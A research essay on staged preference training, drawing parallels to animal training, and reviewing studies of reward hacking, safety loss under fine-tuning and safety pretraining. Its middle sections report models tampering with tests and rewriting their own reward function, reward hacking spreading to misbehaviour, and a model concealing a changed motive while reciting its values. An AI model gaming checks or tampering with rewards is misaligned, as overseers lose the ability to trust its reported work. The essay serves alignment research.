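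The formula adds a state's potential when the learner enters that state and subtracts it when the learner leaves, so the potentials on any route cancel except those at the start and the end. If the end has a potential of 0, every route from the same start gets the same total bonus, −Φ(start), so the bonuses don't change which route is best.

The theorem therefore guarantees that the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal with and without the bonus. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

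Intermediate steps can still earn rewards under this rule. In one test task, an agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the goal. The agent can't collect the same reward repeatedly, because the state records which flags it has.

### Why the guarantee does not cover stages

The theorem applies to two versions of a task that have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and differ only in the bonus, which stays in place throughout. A staged curriculum instead changes the data. The best behaviour for the first stage may not be the best for the last, and the theorem does not ensure that later training will remove behaviour learned in the first stage.

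A bonus of this kind can't favour one answer to a prompt over another. If the prompt is the starting state and the end of the answer is a final state with a potential of 0, every answer gets the same total bonus, −Φ(prompt), which cancels when DPO subtracts one response's reward from the other's. An early stage that favours a rough answer over a worse one must therefore use some other kind of reward, which the theorem does not cover.

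Preference pairs can also undo an early reward by later marking the same response as rejected. For example, in the shaping-style version of Curri-DPO, the chosen response improves from R3 to R2 and finally to R1, the best of the four. In a simplified model, every response's score starts at 0. Each stage raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, until the gap between them is 4.

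| Stage | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. R3 over R4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2. R2 over R3 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 3. R1 over R2 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

R3 has the highest score after the first stage but finishes below where it started, because it is the rejected response in the second stage. If training stopped after the first stage, the model would favour R3 over both better responses. In a real model, responses share parameters, so answers similar to R3 could keep some of the early gain even after R3 loses it.

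### When "chosen" only means less bad

PKU-SafeRLHF resembles the first stage of such a curriculum without the later stages. Its annotators marked the safer of two responses, but the safer response was usually still unsafe. In one example, the user asks for help getting fuel without paying. The chosen response gives advice, while the rejected one gives none.

Kumar and colleagues describe the labels as "effectively inverted", but their figures suggest that this is rare. From the percentages in their audit, we can work out how many pairs were of each kind:

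| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only the pairs in the first row directly teach a model to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one. Most pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF compare two unsafe answers. The labels may rank those answers correctly, but these pairs never show the model an acceptable one. Most pairs in HH-RLHF compare two safe answers, so their labels have little to do with safety.

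Training on pairs of unsafe answers might still help. A model could learn that less harm is better and extend this to refusing, or it could learn to comply in a milder way. Kumar and colleagues trained only on pairs like those in the first row, so their results do not show which is more likely.

The actual Curri-DPO always favours R1, so the model never has to unlearn a response that an earlier stage favoured. But R1 is only the best of four responses, and all four could be unsafe. Staged-Competence is better protected against this because all its chosen responses had passed a safety filter.

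### From minor gaming to serious gaming

Rewarding a minor fault might also encourage a worse one. Researchers have studied this mostly through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Their experiments generally use reinforcement learning, where a model can discover loopholes by trial and error, which it can't do in DPO on a fixed dataset.

In the best-known early experiment, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to game them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the sequence as running from simple exploitation of badly specified tasks to manipulation of the reward itself. Denison's team then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function, which the models had never been trained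 to do.

Some models did rewrite it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate below 1% in environments left out of training. Retraining the models on behaviour without gaming did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless. Correcting the early, minor behaviour may therefore leave some of what the model generalized from it.

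Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of risks of this kind and judged the evidence from this study "weakly plausible". Their main doubt is whether the behaviour would appear without a curriculum built to encourage it. The result is also stronger evidence about generalization than about order, since training on the same tasks in a random mixture might have had the same effect.

### A small fault that later training amplifies

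*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) started with a fault that nobody had planted. It used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution and the test that checks it, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test. The researchers can easily tell which it did by checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

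In the first stage, models learned to copy solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed its test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept had passed by cheating. The second stage was reinforcement learning on new puzzles, with a reward for passing the test.

At the start of the second stage, the models hardly ever cheated. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was cheating on more than 96% of puzzles. Two comparisons point to the early examples as the cause:

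- The same model did not learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning.
- When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the first stage, cheating stayed near zero throughout the second, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles honestly.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples, while two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning without them still learned to cheat.

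The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a programming test that offers different ways to cheat. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. This model had tampered with the test on the puzzles, but its cheating solutions on HumanEval produced the answers that the visible tests expected without solving the general problem. Khalifa and colleagues identified these cases using another model, whose agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

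Checking the models' behaviour after the first stage would have revealed almost nothing here. Inspecting the training examples would have exposed the problem, and removing the bad ones prevented it. Developers who train on preference data in stages could similarly check the chosen responses in each stage as well as the model's behaviour at the end of it.

### Gaming that spreads to other misbehaviour

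The effects can extend beyond gaming. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about loopholes. They then scored it on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague for wrongdoing to increase its own influence. The average score rose only in runs where the model learned to game the tests.

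Telling the model during training that gaming was acceptable in this case mostly prevented the spread. The model still gamed the tests, but its misbehaviour score was close to that of models that had never learned to game tests. What a model generalizes from a rewarded behaviour may therefore depend on how the training presents that behaviour. Animal trainers lack this remedy because they cannot tell an animal that a reward is only for practice. The remedy may be unreliable, though, because Jose and Stastny note that a similar study by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

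Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model this explanation before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view in a wide range of tests and defended it when challenged. After it learned to reward hack, however, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

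The documents had already raised one of the ten measures before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when the researchers left that measure out. As in the puzzle experiment, tests between the stages gave little warning of the next stage's effect. The model appeared to have learned the intended lesson, yet it generalized worse from its later training.

### Easy tasks first, gaming sooner

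These experiments varied what the early stages contained, whereas in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) varied the order of the same programming problems. They trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning in environments with known loopholes, and recorded the first step at which the models gamed the reward in at least half of their answers. Models that started with easy problems reached this point earlier than models trained in many of the other orders.

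Their suggested explanation is that an easy-first order concentrates hard problems late in training, when honest answers that could compete with gaming are rare. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this could work, because the method divides each answer's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation. Suppose 1% of answers game the reward, and that gaming and honest success both earn 1 while failure earns 0:

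| Problem | Honest successes | Gaming's share of rewarded answers | Push towards each gaming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1 in 51 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 2% | 1 in 3 | 5.7 |

A gaming answer gets nearly six times as strong a push on the hard problem, and honest answers supply much less competition.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It tested five finished models on text-based games with loopholes, and gaming increased with difficulty in most models and games. When the models could remember earlier games, gaming tended to recur once it had started. But these models were not being trained, so the results do not show that concentrating hard problems late in training makes gaming take over sooner.

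Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when gaming will take over under other orders. They used it to choose four promising orders, then tested them in real training. On average, training ran nearly twice as long (96.6% longer) before gaming took over than it did with four simpler orders. The models also wrote slightly more correct, honest code before gaming took over.

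A better order only delayed the problem, because the loopholes were still there. The experiments also used fairly small models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters). Even so, they are a direct warning about easy-to-hard training when the reward has a flaw the model can find on its own.

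## Return to earlier behaviour, and whether teaching preferences sooner prevents it

A trained behaviour can also give way to an older one. Some animals that had performed a trick well for months slowly replaced it with a natural behaviour of their species. Language models that have learned to refuse harmful requests can start complying again after further training, even on harmless data. If older behaviours tend to return, one remedy would be to teach a preference early enough that it becomes one of them.

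### Animals that gave up a rewarded trick

Keller and Marian Breland studied under Skinner, then started a business that trained animals for television, museums and shop displays. By 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 animals from 38 species. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they described cases in which their methods had failed.

One raccoon had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box to earn food. It quickly learned to pick up a single coin. When the trainers introduced the box, the raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the trainers then required two coins per reward, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing earned no food, yet it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave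 up on the display.

Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first they ran eagerly back and forth, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

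Chickens misbehaved in several displays. In one, the bird was supposed to pull a loop to release a plastic capsule down a slide, then peck the capsule off the end towards a spectator. About 20% of the chickens instead grabbed the capsules, dragged them into the cage and hammered them on the floor. Almost all of these birds had pecked properly while the capsules lay still, and began grabbing them only when they started to roll.

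In another display, a chicken swung a small bat by pulling a loop and earned food if the ball reached the back fence. A cage kept the bird away from the ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained birds chased the ball all over the field and pecked at it, although they had never touched it before and got no food for doing so.

A third group only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds. More than half of them scratched at it vigorously, so the Brelands turned the display into a "dancing chicken". One bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a three-hour day. The scratching didn't delay the food, and the Brelands accepted that it might be the kind of superstitious behaviour Skinner described. They thought the other cases needed a different explanation.

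### Why rewards did not prevent the drift

In each case the animals had turned to something their species does to get food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root in the ground, and chickens scratch for food and hammer open seed pods. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Strong instinctive behaviour close to the trained response gradually takes over, even if the animal then gets its reward later or not at all.

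These results contradicted reward theory. The pigs' rooting grew stronger even though it delayed their food, which should have weakened it. Rooting and rubbing also took extra effort, when the animals should have settled on the easiest way to earn food. And hunger made the rooting worse, when it should have made the pigs deliver their coins faster. The Brelands traced the theory's failures to three hidden assumptions: that an animal starts as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that trainers can attach any response to any stimulus about equally well.

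Their article is a report from experienced trainers, not a controlled experiment. They picked their examples from a larger set of failures and gave proportions only for the chickens. Most of the chickens learned the capsule task, so drift was common but not inevitable.

In a 2001 interview on CattleDog Publishing's website, Marian Breland Bailey recalled how people reacted to the article. Biologists, anthropologists and many psychologists welcomed it, but some behaviour analysts in Skinner's tradition thought the Brelands were abandoning operant conditioning. She considered this a misreading, because the Brelands only wanted people to look at more species. Skinner misread it the same way at first, she said, "But we made up with him." The business trained more than 15,000 animals over 47 years, so drift evidently limited the method without making it useless.

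A leading later explanation is that the coin becomes a signal for food. Brown and Jenkins's pigeons had pecked a lit key that only signalled food. In 1969 Williams and Williams cancelled the food whenever a pigeon pecked the lit key, and many birds kept pecking. A pig that keeps getting food after handling coins may likewise begin to treat the coins as food and root at them. This would explain why the problem took weeks to appear and why hunger made it worse. Timberlake's work on natural feeding behaviour helps to explain why chickens attacked capsules that moved, as live prey does, and left the still ones alone.

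If this explanation is right, the reward itself strengthens the unwanted behaviour, because every delivery of food makes the coin a better signal of food. Drift is then more than an old habit returning as the training wears off.

### Resurgence

An older behaviour can also return because a reward has stopped. Resurgence is the return of an earlier trained behaviour when a newer one no longer earns anything. Leitenberg, Rawson and Bath demonstrated it with rats in 1970:

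1. The rats learned to press a lever for food.
2. The first lever stopped giving food and a second lever started to. The rats switched to the second.
3. The second lever stopped giving food too. The rats pressed the first lever again, although it still gave them nothing.

Behaviour becomes more varied during extinction, so a rat might press the old lever just because it is trying many things. Later experimenters checked for this by adding a lever that had never given food. If a rat presses the old lever much more than the new one, its training history must be affecting what it tries.

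### Elasticity in language models

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that language models have a similar tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Suppose training on one dataset has changed a model's behaviour. The model is elastic if a simple procedure, using a much smaller dataset, can bring it back to within a fixed distance of its original behaviour.

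Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that the further alignment training has moved a model from that behaviour, the faster the model returns to it when trained in the opposite direction.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large dataset for pretraining, a small one for alignment and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to each of the other two datasets worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two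 springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

However, the proof describes a model trained on all three datasets together. It accounts for the datasets' sizes but not their order, so it gives no reason to expect early data to have a more lasting effect than an equal amount of late data. It also assumes that the probabilities of texts in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers acknowledge as the theory's main limitation.

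To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a copy after each third of the data. They collected each copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier ones' answers. These are the training losses for Llama 2 7B when they used the first and third copies:

| Fine-tuning data | Third copy learns from first | First copy learns from third |
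|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.167 | 0.235 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.201 | 0.254 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.285 | 0.288 |

Going backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across models, datasets and pairs of copies, though the difference was often tiny for safety. The two directions also use different texts. If the first copy's answers are more predictable, any model would learn them with a lower loss. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would show whether this is the reason.

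The rebound experiments were closer to a test of safety. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The decline slowed after the initial drop. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

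The best evidence for elasticity here is that more safety training led to a worse final result, since ordinary learning from the unsafe answers would not obviously produce this. This finding also suggests that safety gains from methods such as Staged-Competence might disappear faster under later training, because these methods move a model further from its starting point.

But the second dataset always taught the opposite of the first, so some of the apparent return to pretraining must be the model learning from the second dataset. Rebound also appeared when the researchers reversed the order and trained on negative reviews before positive ones, which makes a particular pull towards bad behaviour a less likely cause.

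### Losing safety through ordinary fine-tuning

Useful training can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect, a more common risk than developers making a model unsafe on purpose. Maini, Goyal and colleagues measured this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The share of harmful requests that succeeded nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%.

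Reasoning data carries a similar risk. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies how training on worked reasoning can weaken the safeguards of Qwen models. Its 10,000 main training examples contain no harmful content. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, but nearly all because a science problem mentioned the poison ricin.

The makeup of the later data affects how safe a model remains. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reduced the share of safety examples in fine-tuning and found that models without earlier safety training became less safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a deliberate attack can undo a model's safety training with as few as ten adversarial examples.

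The length of the later training matters too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave on unrelated questions. The models learned the coding task before they began to misbehave more widely. In one example, a model trained for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its task performance and its alignment.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on roughly 1.9 million further conversations about Python and multiple-choice questions. When asked to choose between two written actions in situations such as an AI facing shutdown, the models picked the misaligned one about as often as before the extra training. The test did not measure whether they refused harmful requests. The extra data also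 kept the models practising the multiple-choice format, which may have helped keep their answers stable.

### Which animal process fits best

These findings resemble instinctive drift only loosely, because drift happens while the trained behaviour still earns a reward.

| Process | What happens to the reward | What happens to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instinctive drift | It continues | Natural behaviour replaces the trained response |
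| Extinction | It stops | The trained response declines |
| Resurgence | It stops for the newer response | An older trained response returns |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | Safe answers play no part in training | Refusals may weaken |

The results in *Safety Mid-Training* are evidence against drift, in which trained behaviour gets worse despite continued rewards, as the pigs' did. Safety declined as safe answers made up a smaller share of the training data, so continued training on them seems to protect it.

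Extinction isn't an exact match either, and forgetting better describes the effect of mathematics training. An animal in extinction performs the behaviour and gets nothing for it, but a model training on mathematics problems usually has no occasion to refuse anything. After release, the model's weights normally stay fixed, so refusing requests without reward doesn't make it less likely to refuse later ones.

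Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments are different again, because they directly reward the opposite behaviour. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* illustrates this with a dog that has learned not to take food from the table. One day the dog is left alone with the Thanksgiving turkey and eats it, and that single large reward may undo all its earlier training.

Reinforcement learning with a reference model can produce something much closer to extinction. In the formula behind DPO, ideal training makes each response's probability proportional to q × exp(reward/β), where q is the response's probability under the reference model. If every response earns the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and only q remains, so training pulls the model back to the reference model. If that reference is a copy from before safety training, the old behaviour returns even though it earns no more reward than any other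 behaviour.

This also looks like resurgence, but a convincing test would need a control equivalent to the lever that never gave food. Researchers could teach a model one style of answer, replace it with a second, and then stop rewarding the second. Resurgence would mean that the first style then appeared more often than a comparable third style the model had never been trained to use. To test for instinctive drift, they would keep rewarding the second style and see whether an older habit grew anyway. The fine-tuning experiments described here didn't include either test.

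### The case for training when young

*Alignment Fine-Tuning* puts "train when young" first among its six ideas. The neuroscientist who wrote it reports that newly weaned rats learn arbitrary perceptual tasks much faster and more reliably than adults. Puppies that attend early classes do better in later, more complex training. Dogs that start training as adults are harder to teach, and what they learn is more brittle.

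These are a trainer's observations, and the post cites no studies for them. The observation about rats is about how easily they learn, so only the one about dogs bears directly on whether early lessons last longer.

The neuroscientist suggests two reasons. Young brains may be easier to train because they have learned less. More speculatively, mammals may have evolved to learn readily while they depend on their parents and to change less afterwards, which would protect what their parents taught them. A language model has no such period built in. The closest equivalent is its learning rate, which developers choose and can raise again whenever they start a new round of training.

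The neuroscientist proposes starting a language model's preference training as soon as the model shows recognizably good or bad behaviour, and repeating it at intervals throughout training. Early values might then affect how the model learns everything else, which would make them harder to override. The neuroscientist also recommends freezing most of the weights after release and making any later changes very slowly.

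The older behaviour won in the Brelands' cases of instinctive drift, but pigs' tendency to root comes from evolution rather than an early lesson. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether early learning outlasts later learning. Resurgence does involve an earlier lesson, but it shows only that the lesson can return after a newer one stops working.

### Putting safety into pretraining

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tried using human preferences in pretraining, with models of roughly 100 million parameters. They labelled the pretraining text according to preference scores so that the models could learn to tell preferred text from unwanted text. According to Maini and colleagues, these models produced less toxic text than models that had learned the preferences in fine-tuning. This was early evidence for teaching preferences during pretraining, but lower toxicity doesn't by itself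 show that the preferences would survive further training.

Maini and colleagues tested survival directly. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They then added moral education, which presents the same lessons as articles. After pretraining, all the models learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then trained on GSM8K. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded at the end:

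| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags and a safer way of generating text | 8.4% |

Removing harmful text from the training data made the model less safe, perhaps because the model never learned to recognize what it should refuse. Adding explanations and refusals helped, and the benefit lasted through two later rounds of training. The method in the last row also changes how the model generates text. The researchers inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later generates text, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that tag.

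After GSM8K training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags had been in the pretraining data, compared with about 30% when they appeared only in instruction training. This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the model with tags in pretraining was trained on far more tagged text, and then on more of it in instruction training. Its 8% also matches the full method's result, so it was probably trained on the rewritten text, refusals and moral education as well.

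*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) says that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later. It bases this on Maini and colleagues and on related work by some of the same researchers, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

### Whether the start is the best time

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the same kinds of safety data to test when in pretraining to introduce them. It trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and compared them with a model that saw only safe text throughout. The models that received the safety data at 20% or 60% also trained only on safe text until that point.

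The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, starting after about 20% gave the safest model after fine-tuning on GSM8K. With the search procedure that avoids harm tags, starting immediately was best. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general understanding of language before it can learn safety lessons well, while the tags work better the longer the model has trained with them.

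The models that started earlier also saw more safety data, because they trained on the mixture containing it for 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens respectively. More data can't explain why starting at 20% beat starting at once, so this result is some evidence that timing matters and that starting as early as possible isn't best. However, the reported variation comes from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining, so a difference between two training runs could be luck. All three models also trained on safety data until the end of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of early safety data would last without more of it later.

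Tice and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They wrote millions of news reports, research papers and stories about AI systems in difficult situations. In one set of these documents, the AI chose the aligned action. Adding this set to pretraining, at about 1% of the text, lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On textbook questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out discussion of AI without adding any documents lowered the two rates only to 31% and 22%.

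All the models then went through the same instruction training and DPO, with 270,000 preference pairs. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The early effect survived substantial preference training, but most of the pairs covered subjects such as chat, mathematics and coding. Only about 26,000 concerned safety, and these focused on toxic content and dangerous requests, not on power-seeking or deception by AI systems. The pairs therefore did little to counter what the documents had taught, and the result can't show how well DPO would have taught the same lesson.

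The researchers also trained a version that saw the documents only in the final billion tokens of pretraining. This late version used 500 million tokens of documents, compared with about 5.5 billion in the version that spread them throughout. Before DPO, the late version had the lower misalignment rate. After DPO, its rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the other version.

Eleven times as much data thus gave an advantage of two percentage points, with one training run for each version. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the earliest training has the strongest effect. The learning rate may be part of the reason. The researchers raised it again for the final stage, to three quarters of its original peak, so the late documents led to larger updates than data at the end of a training run often does.

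Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures protected them consistently. In the conversations about Python, the models with the added documents and the ordinary models had both kept their preferences. The early data mainly gave the models a better starting point, and neither test shows that it made a preference harder to remove.

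### How little later data it takes

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later examples contradict earlier lessons. They used midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and fine-tuning, to teach models about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about clerks who choose whatever makes the most profit.

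The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice. Finally, they tested them on assignments where the motives conflicted. The table shows how often a model with 110 billion parameters followed the motive from its documents:

| Motive in the documents | No conflicting examples in fine-tuning | 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
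| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% amounts to 164 examples, while the earlier documents contained 190 million tokens, more than 2,000 times as much text. Yet after training on the conflicting examples, the first model mostly chose profit. It still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

This is a striking result against early training as a safeguard, but the early and later training differed in more than timing. The later examples showed the model the same kind of decision that the test required, in the same format. Most conditions also had only one training run.

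Early documents helped more when fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, leaving models to learn the other two from the documents. Compliance with those two rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains were smaller when the documents described those rules instead of demonstrating them.

The kind of later training also matters. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 points when measured after supervised fine-tuning, but by 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues also summarize conflicting results from 2026. Researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training on reasoning, while researchers at Anthropic found that improvements could persist through reinforcement learning.

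*Safety Mid-Training* reports a more hopeful result for this stage. Its models stayed safe as the researchers reduced the share of safety data in later fine-tuning, while models without the extra stage became less safe. This is evidence that safe behaviour persists when later data contains little about safety, which is a milder test than data that contradicts the earlier training. However, the models with the extra stage had also seen more safety data in total.

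### The same data, early or late

A fair test of "train when young" would hold the safety data fixed and change only when the model sees it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* comes closest to this. In it, refusals survived later DPO better when the safety text came after the web text than before it. Together with the results from Tice and colleagues, this suggests that late pretraining may be at least as good a time to introduce safety data as the beginning.

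The case for teaching preferences in pretraining rather than fine-tuning is somewhat stronger, because Maini and colleagues found large differences between the two after later training on mathematics. But the models they taught in pretraining also trained on far more safety data. A better comparison would use the same documents, repeated equally often and at the same learning rate, at the start of pretraining, at its end or in fine-tuning. Every model would then train on the same unrelated data and, separately, on the same conflicting data.

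This experiment would have to be run separately with preference pairs. Maini et al., Tice et al. and Baines et al. taught values in pretraining or midtraining through documents, refusals and tags, but none of them moved DPO to an earlier stage.
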